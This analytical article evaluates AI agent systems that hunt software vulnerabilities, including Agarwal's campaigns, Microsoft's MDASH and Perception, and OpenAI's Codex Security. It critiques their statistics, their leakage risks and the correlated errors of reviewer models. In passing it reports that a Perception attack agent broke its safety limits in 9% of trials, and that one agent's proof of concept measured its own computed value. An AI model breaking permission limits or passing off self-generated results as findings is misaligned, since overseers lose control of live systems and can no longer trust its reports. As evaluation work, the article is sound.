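Agarwal's first campaign on OpenSSL used more than 80 agents. They reported a flaw in the code that decrypts messages in the CMS format. The supposed flaw was a Bleichenbacher padding oracle, a well-known kind of weakness in encryption software.

A CMS message can carry the key that decrypts its contents. The sender pads this key in a fixed pattern and encrypts it so that only the recipient can read it. An attacker who intercepts the message can send the recipient many altered copies. If the recipient's software reacts differently when a copy happens to have valid padding, each reaction reveals a little about the key, and after enough attempts the attacker can work it out.

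The agents assumed that valid padding meant the software had recovered the real key, so decryption would succeed and the attacker would notice. That holds only for the original message. An altered copy with valid padding contains a wrong key, so the contents fail an integrity check, just as they do when the padding is invalid. The attacker sees the same failure in both cases and can't tell whether the padding was valid.

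All ten agents assigned to this candidate confirmed it, including a more capable model acting as arbiter, and it received a severity score of 5.9. Another agent, with no knowledge of the discussion, then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. Both cases with a wrong key returned identical values, which refuted the claim. Agarwal writes in places that all 80 or more agents endorsed the flaw, but mentions only the ten in the detailed account.

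Agarwal traces the mistake partly to the work on the C++ standard, where agents could only reason about a text. They did the same with OpenSSL, although they could have run the code from the start. Agarwal then made the practical test mandatory and drew 56 rules from the campaign's errors and near misses. About 30 of these rules also applied to wolfSSL. A second OpenSSL campaign using the revised method found the flaw that received the CVE.

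Practical tests can mislead too. In the wolfSSL campaign, a proof of concept seemed to detect secret data leaking from the library, but it was detecting a value it had computed itself. XBOW's agent made a similar mistake when it read the password file on its own machine. Agarwal added a rule that a proof of concept must measure the target's behaviour.

### A real flaw that every reviewer rejected

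The opposite error occurred in lcms2. The function CubeSize() calculates the size of a table of colour values. With certain dimensions, the result is too large for the space reserved for it, so the library gets a size that is too small. The reviewers unanimously marked the candidate "DO NOT FILE" because they believed an attacker would need a file of at least 174 MB to trigger the flaw and had no plausible way to deliver it.

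Another agent, given the different task of searching the possible table dimensions, then found a 4.8 KB file that triggered the same flaw, which became CVE-2026-41254. Agarwal credits this agent in one passage and a human override in another. Both accounts can be true if Agarwal reopened the case and the agent found the smaller file.

The reviewers' objection would have been reasonable if 174 MB had been the minimum. The practical test couldn't correct their mistake because rejected candidates don't normally reach it. Agarwal recovered one real flaw from the rejected candidates but didn't check a random sample of the rest, so nobody knows how many other real flaws were rejected. One proposed remedy, which Agarwal hasn't tested, is an agent that argues for a candidate after every unanimous rejection.

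### Why reviewers make the same mistakes

Agarwal concludes from these cases that unanimity alone shouldn't raise confidence. Extra reviewers help only if their errors are independent, and ten reviewers will endorse a false candidate as readily as two if it misleads all of them.

Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

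Agarwal cites this study as a reason to use a critic from another model family, but its results give only limited support for that choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Both figures are adjusted for accuracy, and the second is also adjusted for other traits. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them, so a critic from a rival company may become less independent as models improve. However, Kim and colleagues tested general knowledge, and errors in reading code may follow a different pattern.

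Agarwal's own evidence for the critic is more favourable. In the libfuse campaign, Codex found three bugs that the Claude reviewers had missed and errors in 3 of 19 fixes they had approved. The sample is small. Agarwal also didn't run a matching trial in which Claude reviewed Codex's work, so the gains may reflect a difference in skill between the models as well as different blind spots.

Newer data show how little voting can help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, likewise found no consistent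 gain in accuracy from polling models, even at 25 times the cost.

AI judges also tend to approve what they are shown. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs, some of which human experts had already labelled. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges voted against it raised this to 30.9%.

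Jain and colleagues halved the error of the best veto by using a statistical correction fitted to examples labelled by humans. Agarwal attributes this twofold improvement to the veto itself, presenting it as twice as good as an ensemble of 14 models and as support for the kill mandate. The correction estimates what share of a model's output is valid but doesn't identify which comments are wrong, so it couldn't replace a reviewer in Agarwal's pipeline.

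Agreement between models is sometimes good evidence that an answer is correct. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement across different models was the best practical way to choose among 12 candidate answers to reasoning problems. On one set of competition mathematics problems, it picked a correct answer whenever the candidates included one. It worked because the models made different mistakes, and a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so different mistakes usually lead to different answers. But a reviewer's verdict on a flaw is only yes or no, so two reviewers who are both wrong always agree, even if they are wrong for different reasons.

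In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers for most software changes. This proposal relies much more heavily on agreement. The main safeguard against missed defects would be to run several independent agents, possibly on different models, and approve a change only if they agree. If approval must be unanimous, a single objection blocks the change. That helps when at least one agent sees the problem, but in the OpenSSL case none of the ten did. Monperrus concedes that an agent may overlook the same weaknesses that its model family tends to write.

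### Experiments that change the reviewer

Agarwal never ran an ablation, which means removing one part of a system and measuring what changes. The campaign therefore can't show whether the kill mandates, the withheld context, the critic or the practical test contributed most to its results. Several 2026 experiments isolate some of these parts, though in other systems.

In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) ran an agent that attacks websites ten times with an AI reviewer and ten times without. The target was Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online shop used for training. Moutesidis fixed the design and the statistical tests before the first run. Median precision was 47% with the reviewer and 35% without. The reviewed reports were only slightly shorter, with a median of 16.5 findings compared with 17.5.

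A follow-up of 40 runs measured the effect of the AI reviewer separately from that of the fixed rules that enforce its verdicts. The rules alone rejected no false findings, so the improvement came from the AI reviewer. With both in place, the system kept 76 of 81 real findings (94%) but rejected only about 23% of the false ones. The AI reviewers also restored three of five real findings that other automatic checks had wrongly marked as false, a task that Agarwal's pipeline left to a human.

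These numbers have their own weakness. A model from the same family as the agent decided which findings were real, and a planned human check hadn't yet taken place. Scoring had already been a problem in an earlier pilot, which seemed to show a clear benefit from the reviewer. When Moutesidis told an AI to attack that result, it found that the scoring program relied on keywords fitted to the titles of the findings it was scoring. Agarwal's study, in which one person ran and classified everything, could contain similar errors that nobody has looked for.

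How agents disagree also matters. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) compared ways of reviewing 100 real software changes. They measured how well each method's comments matched those of human reviewers, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A single AI reviewer scored 0.495 and two independent ones scored 0.503. A reviewer paired with a critic that could challenge its review scored lower, at 0.457.

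The pair failed by agreeing too easily. In one case, the critic endorsed the reviewer's vague suspicions and added another. In a second, the critic spotted a real bug but dropped the objection when the reviewer replied confidently without citing any code. Qiu and Gill then changed the instructions so that the critic had to say whether an objection rested on specific code, and the reviewer had to cite code when answering a less specific objection. The score rose to 0.533, the best of the group. But they revised the instructions after studying failures on the same benchmark, so part of the gain may not carry over to other code. Agarwal's first round similarly counts a refutation only if it is grounded in the code.

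*OpenAnt*, an open-source scanner from the security company Knostic, filters findings in stages, much as Agarwal's campaign does. Korda and Evron (2026) ran it on eight open-source projects, and one model flagged 376 pieces of code. The same model then had to act as an outside attacker with only a web browser and no administrator's password, and to try several attacks before giving up. It kept 190 of the 376. Another model wrote and ran a test for each of the 190, and 144 tests reproduced the flaw.

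In OpenSSL, the number of findings fell from 28 to 3 to 1. The scanner may have removed 27 false alarms, or it may have discarded some real flaws. OpenSSL is a library that many kinds of program use, so an attacker limited to a browser may be the wrong model for some of its flaws. Korda and Evron didn't measure recall, so their results don't show which happened. An AI also wrote the tests that count as confirmation, and the paper doesn't report verdicts from the maintainers.

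The table compares three tests that measured both sides of a reviewer's work. The QASecClaw result comes from *Beyond QASecClaw* (2026), which summarises how well an agent filters warnings from an ordinary code scanner.

| Reviewer | Effect on valid findings | False findings removed | Who decided what was valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most single AI judges (Jain and colleagues) | Kept over 96% | Under 25% | Human experts |
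| Veto by 4 of 14 judges (Jain and colleagues) | Kept 95.5% | 30.9% | Human experts |
| AI reviewer with fixed rules (Moutesidis) | Kept 93.8% | 22.6% | An AI model |
| QASecClaw (*Beyond QASecClaw*) | Recall fell by 3.1% | 88.6% | A benchmark's answer key |

QASecClaw's much better result may partly reflect an easier test. Its benchmark is public and artificial, and Korda and Evron warn that models may have seen such benchmarks in training and that the names of test cases can reveal the answers. *Beyond QASecClaw* also mentions that the developers of another system, Evident, tried AI judges and found that the judges missed confirmed bugs with every model tested. The QASecClaw figure is not enough reason to expect an AI reviewer to remove nine-tenths of the false alarms in unfamiliar code.

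Using the model that is best at finding flaws as the reviewer may not help either. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) tested whether 27 models could find flaws and avoid reporting them in code where they had been fixed. GPT-5.5 was the best at finding flaws but was comparatively likely to report them in fixed code. The much weaker GPT-5 Nano was less likely to do so, although a model can also do well on this measure by barely attempting the task.

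Agents can also put their objections into a form that people can inspect. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, asked two coding agents to rewrite the rules of CodeQL, a widely used code scanner, to stop it raising a specific kind of false alarm. The agents succeeded in 56% and 62% of cases when they had a human-designed rule to adapt, but in only 28% without one. A developer can read the new rule and run it on old vulnerabilities to check that it still catches them. When the researchers ran this check on their own rules, the rules no longer caught one of eight known flaws.

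## Microsoft's MDASH: more than 100 agents that search, debate and prove

Agarwal, working alone on a $250 subscription, ran a debate among AI agents. Microsoft uses a similar debate in MDASH ("multi-model agentic scanning harness"), a system that searches the source code of Windows and other large programs for flaws. Several of its designers, including Taesoo Kim, joined Microsoft after winning a US government contest for such systems. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* presented the design and first results in May 2026. Most of the four scores were close to perfect, but three came from very small tests.

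### The five stages

In the *prepare* stage, MDASH indexes the code and studies its change history to work out where an attacker could get in. In the *scan* stage, agents that Microsoft calls auditors read the code and write up candidate findings with their evidence. Other agents, called debaters, then *validate* each candidate by arguing for and against the claims that an attacker can reach the faulty code and could exploit it. Next, MDASH removes duplicates, for instance by grouping findings that a single patch would fix. In the *prove* stage, an agent writes an input meant to trigger the flaw and runs the software on it. For C and C++ programs, the agent can use a tool that stops the program as soon as it misuses memory.

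In *From research to reality*, a Microsoft interview from July 2026, Kim explains why MDASH uses so many agents. An agent told only to find bugs spends much of its time working out what counts as one, and an agent given a long list of bug types gets distracted. Each specialised agent therefore looks for one type, often using a past vulnerability as an example. When Kim's team learns of a flaw that the existing agents can't find, it builds a new agent from past flaws and their patches. A general-purpose model also reads the code and catches more than half of all the bugs, but Kim describes these as relatively shallow, so the specialised agents matter mostly for the harder ones.

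Human experts can supply knowledge that the models lack by writing plugins. Microsoft wrote one for clfs.sys, the part of Windows that manages log files, because an agent can't test a suspected flaw there without building a log file that gets past the component's checks. The agents can also use conventional analysis tools such as CodeQL, which trace how data moves through a program with far less computation than a language model needs.

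### What a failed refutation is worth

Kim's team based the debate on its own arguments with developers, who often answered a bug report by pointing out that the behaviour was documented and intentional. One debater defends the software as its developer would, while another takes an attacker's view and argues that the flaw is worth fixing. The debaters then vote, and if they disagree, MDASH marks the finding as less certain and spends more effort checking it later.

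Agarwal's pipeline dropped most refuted candidates before any agent had run the code, so MDASH's rule is less likely to discard real flaws that look doubtful. Kim doesn't describe what happens when every debater rejects a candidate. Agarwal's reviewers all rejected the real flaw in lcms2.

Microsoft also treats the debate as evidence. If an auditor flags some code and a debater running on a different model can't refute the claim, the finding becomes more credible. This is sound in principle, and Bayes' rule shows by how much:

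odds after the debate = odds before × (share of real flaws that survive ÷ share of false alarms that survive)

Suppose one candidate in five is real, so the odds are 1 to 4. If 95% of real flaws survive the debate but only 19% of false alarms do, real flaws are five times as likely to survive. The odds become 5 to 4, and a surviving candidate has a 56% chance of being real. The AI reviewer that Moutesidis tested was much less selective. It kept about 94% of real findings and 77% of false ones, which would raise the chance only from 20% to 23%. If the same misleading code fools both models every time, real flaws and false alarms survive at the same rate, and the debate adds nothing.

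Microsoft hasn't published these two shares for its debaters, so outsiders can't tell which case is closest. Using a different model should help somewhat, but capable models from rival companies also share many errors. MDASH uses leading models for the hardest reasoning and for an independent second opinion. To limit cost, it gives much of the routine debating to distilled models, smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. A weak debater may fail to refute a claim only because it can't analyze the code well enough.

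The *prove* stage is therefore the more convincing check, because a developer can rerun the agent's input and see the crash. Microsoft describes MDASH as proving "exploitable bugs", which is a stronger claim than Kim makes. Kim said in July that work was still in progress on automatically writing exploits to show what an attacker would gain.

MDASH also runs this stage only for kinds of flaw that an input can visibly trigger. Kim names two kinds that remain hard for it. One is a side channel, where a program leaks a secret through something like its timing. The other is a departure from a formal specification, which Agarwal's agents also had trouble with.

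### Perfect scores on small tests

Microsoft's cleanest test used StorageDrive, a sample device driver that it gives to applicants for security research jobs. The driver contains 21 planted flaws, including errors in locking, arithmetic and the handling of freed memory. Microsoft has never published the code, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. MDASH found all 21 flaws in one run with its default settings and raised no false alarms.

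In two other tests, Microsoft ran MDASH on old versions of clfs.sys and of tcpip.sys, which handles Windows' network traffic, to see whether it would find flaws that the company's security response centre had confirmed over five years. It found 96% of the 28 cases in clfs.sys, which must mean 27, and all 7 in tcpip.sys. The table adds exact 95% confidence intervals and the result from CyberGym, a public benchmark.

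| Test | Found | Recall or success rate | 95% interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws in StorageDrive | 21 of 21 | 100% | 84–100% | None in one run |
| Past cases in clfs.sys | 27 of 28 | 96% | 82–99.9% | Not reported |
| Past cases in tcpip.sys | 7 of 7 | 100% | 59–100% | Not reported |
| CyberGym | 1,333 of 1,507 | 88.45% | 87–90% | Not part of the score |

The lower end of each interval is the recall at which a system would do at least this well by luck only 2.5% of the time. If a system finds each flaw with probability *r*, its chance of finding all 21 is *r*²¹, which equals 0.025 when *r* = 0.84. With seven flaws, the same calculation gives 0.59. A system that misses one flaw in ten would still score 7 out of 7 almost half the time. To raise the lower end to 99%, MDASH would have to find about 370 flaws without missing any.

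Even these ranges assume that the test flaws are a random sample of the flaws that matter, and that finding one doesn't make finding another more likely. StorageDrive meets neither assumption. Its 21 flaws were chosen to test job applicants, so a skilled person can presumably find them in reasonable time. Its range also ignores variation between runs, which can't be measured from a single run. Microsoft concludes that MDASH can approximate professional researchers, but reports no human score on the same driver.

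If the 28 cases are all the confirmed flaws in clfs.sys from those five years, then MDASH's recall on them is 96%. The uncertainty lies in using that figure to predict how MDASH will do on other flaws, which Microsoft itself warns against. It describes the two results as retrospective tests on a limited number of cases. It says they show that MDASH would have been useful had it existed then, but doesn't claim that MDASH will find future flaws in clfs.sys at the same rate.

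The absence of false alarms on StorageDrive is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the driver has so many flaws for its size. Suppose it contains 500 harmless places, a made-up figure, where an agent might raise a false alarm. By the same calculation, raising none is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.7%. In a component with 100,000 harmless places, that rate would produce more than 700 false alarms. Whatever the real figure, a sample driver is bound to be much smaller than Windows.

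Microsoft doesn't say how many false alarms MDASH raised on clfs.sys and tcpip.sys. Recall means little without that number, as Antiproof's roughly 500 candidates per target showed. MDASH may have been far more selective. Microsoft must know how many findings it produced in these runs and could publish the count.

### Leakage from past vulnerabilities

Microsoft chose StorageDrive to rule out leakage, which occurs when information about a test's answers has already reached the system. The tests on past cases are open to doubt because they may have this problem.

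The agents are the more direct route. Microsoft's team built them by studying past CVEs and their patches, and kept adding agents to cover flaws that the existing ones missed. The cases in clfs.sys and tcpip.sys are past Windows flaws with patches, the kind of material the team would have studied. Microsoft doesn't report whether it excluded them when designing the agents. It also credits part of the 96% to the plugin for clfs.sys, but doesn't say whether the experts who wrote the plugin could see the 28 cases at the time.

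The language models' training data may also have included descriptions of the flaws. Windows' source code is private, but the CVE entries are public, and security researchers often publish detailed accounts of what a Windows patch changed. If the training data described how a function in tcpip.sys mishandled a certain kind of packet, a model could have found that flaw partly from memory.

Leakage could make the evidence much weaker without changing the headline figure. Suppose 20 of the 28 cases had influenced the agents, and MDASH found all of those. Only the other eight would then test how well it finds unfamiliar flaws. Its one miss would be among them, so recall on unfamiliar flaws would be 7 out of 8, with a confidence interval from 47% to nearly 100%.

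Microsoft could check this with records it already has. It would pick a cut-off date, build agents only from flaws fixed before then, use models whose training also ended before then, and test on later flaws. If recall stayed near 96%, leakage would not be the explanation. Until somebody runs such a test, the figure is best read as recall on familiar kinds of flaws.

### New flaws in Windows and Linux

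Flaws that nobody had reported before are better evidence than the retrospective scores because leakage is a much smaller concern. Microsoft's engineers used MDASH to find 16 such flaws in Windows' networking and login components, all of which have CVEs. Microsoft rated 4 as critical and 12 as important, the next level down. Five could let an attacker run code over a network, and six could crash or disable a service.

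Microsoft presents all 16 flaws as part of its patch release of 12 May, but in its detailed accounts it dates the patches for two of them, both critical, to April. The May release therefore contained at most 14 of the flaws, including two of the four critical ones. GeekWire reported that all four critical fixes came in May. The total is still 16, but counting them all in May would overstate how many flaws MDASH finds per month.

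Microsoft found these flaws, owns the code, rated their severity and assigned the CVEs, so no other organisation had to agree at any point. The patches are still some evidence that the flaws are real, because changing the network code on so many computers is risky and Microsoft has little reason to do it for an imaginary flaw. Microsoft hasn't published how many candidate flaws MDASH raised, how many its staff rejected, or how much of the work was done by two in-house teams of Windows attack specialists.

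Ten of the 16 flaws were in tcpip.sys. The score of 7 out of 7 covers only past cases, and even this heavily reviewed component had at least ten flaws that weren't among them. Some may be in recent code, but the retrospective test would not have counted any older ones, even though they were already there. Microsoft could eventually estimate what MDASH missed by counting the flaws other people report in code it had already scanned.

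Microsoft also argues that a system built on a single model would tend to miss two of the critical flaws. The evidence for one of them was spread over six source files, and the best clue was another place in the code that performed the same operation correctly. This plausibly explains why the flaws were hard to find, but Microsoft doesn't report running a single model on the same code to test whether it would miss them.

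MDASH's later results on the Linux kernel have the outside confirmation that its Windows results lack. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab, which Kim leads, used MDASH on the kernel. They sent 59 bug reports to the kernel's developers, who had merged 38 fixes (64%) by November. The reports led to 33 CVEs. For eight flaws, the researchers also showed that an ordinary user could take full control of the machine, which is stronger proof than a crash.

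Microsoft doesn't control the Linux kernel, and anyone can read the merged fixes. The 64% could still rise. As with XBOW's bounty reports, it reflects both the system's judgment and that of the people who chose what to send.

### CyberGym: reproducing a flaw from its description

CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, consists of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. Under the standard settings, which Microsoft used, a system gets the vulnerable source code and a general description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The score is the share of tasks on which the system succeeds.

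The benchmark therefore tests whether a system can reproduce a flaw it has been told exists. In real use, nobody supplies a description, most code contains no flaw, and the system has to decide when to report nothing. MDASH's debaters, which are meant to filter out false findings, add little when every task contains a real flaw. The test is closest to the *prove* stage, which Microsoft had to extend so that MDASH could submit its answers.

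Microsoft's analysis of the failures shows how much the description helps. In 82% of the failures where MDASH searched the wrong part of the code, the description was vague and didn't name a function or file. Other failures had little to do with security skill. MDASH sometimes wrote a sound attack but formatted the input for a different testing tool than the one the task expected.

MDASH led the leaderboard in May with 88.45%, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 83.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81.8%. GeekWire points out that companies run the benchmark themselves and submit their own scores. With 1,507 tasks, chance moves a score by less than two points either way, so it can't explain MDASH's lead of more than five points.

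Microsoft used only models that anyone could buy, and infers from this that the harness contributes a great deal. The lead is consistent with that, but MDASH may also have used more computing time per task than the single-model systems did. Testing the same models with and without the debate, using the same computing time, would separate these effects. Microsoft describes swapping models in MDASH as a single configuration change, so this test should be fairly easy for it to run.

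In July Microsoft reported 95.95%, or 1,446 tasks, after adding MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, its first security model trained in-house. GPT-5.4 handled the harder work. CBINEWS's *微软AI安全新方案* (2026) lists the rival scores that Microsoft showed at the launch:

| System | CyberGym score, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 | 95.95% |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber | 85.6% |
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% |
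| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, in Google's CodeMender | 83.2% |

Part of the rise from May could come from a looser measure. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) gives the July figure as the benchmark's "any crash score", a term Microsoft didn't use in May. The name suggests that an input counts if it crashes the program, even through a different flaw from the one described.

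Cost may matter more to customers. Suleyman and Gallot say the new combination costs half as much as leading models because the small model handles most of the work. Reports of its share differ. Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026) gives roughly 95% of the work, while CBINEWS quotes Suleyman as saying it handles up to 90% of the queries. Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* describes the tested system as having 80% of its existing models replaced by the new one. The three figures may measure different things.

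MDASH has left only 61 CyberGym tasks unsolved, so the benchmark can no longer measure much improvement in it. In November Microsoft reported results for the next model, MAI-Cyber-2-Flash, on a newer benchmark, CyberGym-E2E, which also covers discovery. According to TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash*, the model succeeded on 92.3% of tasks, while a larger rival using half its reasoning budget succeeded on 91.5%. The difference is about seven tasks, which could easily be chance. Microsoft's model also reportedly cost less than 2% as much per task, which is more impressive.

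Microsoft left out 92 of the 905 tasks in that test because they overlapped with the model's training data. Excluding them was good practice, and the overlap shows that leakage is a practical problem in this field. Kim's team had also supplied records of past internal scans for training the earlier model. If that model's training data overlapped with a tenth of CyberGym, the effect on its score could be as large as its ten-point lead in July.

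### Project Perception and tests with outsiders

MDASH reads source code, so it can't tell whether a company runs the vulnerable program or whether an attacker could reach it there. Project Perception, a separate Microsoft product, examines the company's live systems. It has three groups of agents, which Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026) names after the teams in a traditional security exercise. Red agents look for ways in, blue agents detect and investigate attacks, and green agents fix weaknesses.

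According to Kim, MDASH passes a suspected flaw in the code to Perception, which checks whether it exists in the customer's own network.

Perception entered public preview on 3 August 2026 (The Next Web, 2026) and became generally available on 17 November under the name Microsoft Perception. MDASH has opened up more slowly. It began with a small private preview, and in September selected US government agencies and their partners could try it too (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*).

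Microsoft keeps people in charge of critical actions by agents that can change a live network. But TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* points out that customers still have to work out which actions need approval and how narrowly they can limit each agent's permissions.

Customers have so far published little about how well the agents find flaws. In its November announcement, Microsoft (2026) quotes the testing company TÜV SÜD praising an agent that sorts security alerts. Microsoft says this agent covers about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue, meaning that it reaches a verdict on them. The figure doesn't measure how many of those verdicts are right.

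The closest thing to an outside test is one Microsoft ran jointly with Incalmo on Perception's agent for attacking web applications. Antipov (2026) reports in *Один ИИ взламывает, второй расследует, третий чинит* that the agent solved 31% of the tasks, compared with 15.2% for OpenAI's Codex, but doesn't give the number of tasks, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. In trials with safety limits, the agent stayed within them 91% of the time. Its failure to do so the other 9% of the time may matter more than its lead over Codex to a customer whose website is live during the test.

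## Codex Security, Big Sleep and AISLE: three scanners and what each vendor publishes

Outsiders could check MDASH's work on Linux because the kernel's developers merged the fixes in public. The vendors of three other code-scanning agents differ widely in how much they publish that outsiders can check. OpenAI has published many percentages for Codex Security but few named flaws. Google keeps a public list of the flaws that its agent Big Sleep has reported. AISLE, a Czech security company, is credited with hundreds of CVEs but has explained little about how it finds them.

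### How Codex Security works

OpenAI launched its scanner in October 2025 as Aardvark and renamed it Codex Security in March 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes four steps. The agent first reads a project's whole repository, which contains its code and the history of every change. It then uses the repository to write a threat model, a description of what the software does, what it trusts and where an attacker could get in. For a photo-sharing site, the threat model would probably list the upload form, because strangers can send files through it.

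The agent then scans each commit, or recorded change to the code, against the threat model and the rest of the repository. When a customer first connects a repository, the agent also scans the older commits. It reads the code, writes tests and runs them, rather than relying on fuzzing, the common technique of feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs.

If the agent finds a possible flaw, it tries to trigger the flaw in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software where an attack can do no damage. OpenAI's coding agent Codex then writes a patch, the scanner checks it, and a person decides whether to accept it.

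Developers can edit the threat model, and when they change a finding's severity, the agent can use the correction in later scans. This should help with flaws that depend on what the owner intended, which XBOW found hard to check. But an error in the threat model can carry over into the agent's findings. If the threat model wrongly lists the upload form as staff-only, the agent may give a serious flaw there a low priority.

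The sandbox test has gaps too. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* says that the agent tests findings "where possible", so some presumably reach users untested. OpenAI also doesn't explain whether an ordinary program or the agent itself decides if a test succeeded, which matters because XBOW's agents couldn't reliably validate their own findings. The system does keep logs of the findings that fail the test, according to Techzine's *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to detect vulnerabilities in AI code*, so developers can check them for real flaws.

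### What OpenAI's figures were divided by

The table lists the main results from OpenAI's two launch posts.

| Reported result | Divided by | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| 92% of flaws found | Known and planted flaws in selected repositories, number not given | OpenAI, from an answer key |
| 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings in 30 days | More than 1.2 million commits | Apparently Codex Security itself |
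| False alarms down by more than 50% | An earlier rate, not given | Not stated |
| Findings with exaggerated severity down by more than 90% | An earlier rate, not given | Not stated |
| "Noise" down by 84% | The earlier level in one customer's or project's code | Not stated |
| 14 CVEs | Nothing, since the number of reports is not given | Maintainers and CVE authorities |

OpenAI presents Aardvark's 92% recall as evidence of "real-world effectiveness". The test used what OpenAI calls "golden" repositories, which contained both known flaws and planted ones. OpenAI hasn't published the number of flaws, so readers can't tell how precise the 92% is. The 95% confidence interval would be 74% to 99% if Aardvark found 23 of 25 flaws, but 90% to 94% if it found 920 of 1,000. OpenAI also hasn't published the split between known and planted flaws, or how many false alarms Aardvark raised in the same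 test. The known flaws could have been in the model's training data, the same problem that affects Microsoft's tests on old Windows code.

The 11,353 critical and high-severity findings are candidate vulnerabilities in customers' code from the trial period, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of them the customers accepted. OpenAI says critical findings appeared in fewer than 0.1% of commits and takes this as a sign that the scanner finds serious problems while "minimizing noise". But that percentage measures only how often the scanner reports a critical finding, not how often it is right. It also leaves out the high-severity findings, which are 13 times as numerous as the 792 critical ones. Counting both, the scanner reported about one finding for every 106 commits.

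OpenAI estimates from its testing that about 1.2% of commits introduce a bug. As a rough comparison, that rate would mean some 14,400 bugs in 1.2 million commits. Codex Security reported almost 80% as many critical and high-severity findings, which seems high because most bugs have no effect on security. Some of the findings may be false or overrated, the trial customers' code may be worse than average, or OpenAI may have counted only security bugs in its estimate. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how the customers judged the findings.

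### A fall of 50% from an unknown start

The claimed fall in false alarms is the most important figure for a customer deciding whether to use the scanner, and the hardest to interpret. OpenAI refers to false positive rates "on detections", which probably means the share of reported flaws that are false. The table shows the effect of halving that share from three hypothetical starting points.

| False share before | False share after | Reports to read per real flaw, before | Reports to read per real flaw, after |
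|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 49% | 50 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 40% | 5 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 10% | 1.25 | 1.1 |

The scanner in the top row went from useless to quite good, while the one in the bottom row was already good and improved so slightly that most developers would hardly notice. Both companies could truthfully announce that false alarms had fallen by half. A customer couldn't tell from those announcements which scanner is now better, even though the one in the bottom row is still far more precise.

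Statisticians usually define the false positive rate differently, as the share of harmless places that a checker flags. If OpenAI means this, the improvement could be tiny in practice. In the earlier example of a program with 10 flaws in 100,000 places, halving the rate would cut false alarms from about 1,000 to 500 but raise precision only from 1% to 2%.

A scanner can also reduce false alarms by reporting less. OpenAI measured the 92% recall before it announced the fall in false alarms, and it gave no new recall figure in March. The scanner may have become better at telling real flaws from false ones, or it may now leave out doubtful cases, some of which are real. A second run on the golden repositories would show which, and OpenAI already knows what flaws they contain.

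The 84% figure is even weaker evidence, because OpenAI presents it as one case and presumably didn't choose the worst one. The scanner also learns from users who change its severity ratings, so part of the 90% fall in exaggerated severity could come from learning each customer's preferences, which is useful but doesn't mean it judges danger more accurately.

### OpenAI's CVEs

CVEs are the part of OpenAI's record that outsiders can check. Aardvark had ten at launch. By March, OpenAI counted fourteen, "with dual reporting on two", but its list of examples contains sixteen. The two extra entries are probably the two OpenSSL flaws. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits both to researchers at AISLE, and one also to another finder, but neither to OpenAI. The other fourteen are in only four projects, and seven are in Thorium, a file-analysis platform from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure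 Security Agency.

Finding a flaw that someone else also found is still evidence of skill, and it supports Project Zero's case for shorter deadlines. But adding OpenAI's list to AISLE's counts those two flaws twice.

### Daybreak and the current cyber models

Codex Security is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for giving defenders access to its models. CyberScoop reported that Daybreak first offered three levels of access, from the ordinary GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for authorised attacks. In August, OpenAI replaced these with two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue removes the outer safeguards that block many security requests to general models. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

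In that announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of requests involving advanced attacks, compared with 2% for the general model GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue. This measures how often a model is willing to respond, so a model that answered everything badly might score well. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's internal test of finding flaws and writing reports about them. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Customers might therefore do better using the general model to read code and the specialised one to write exploits.

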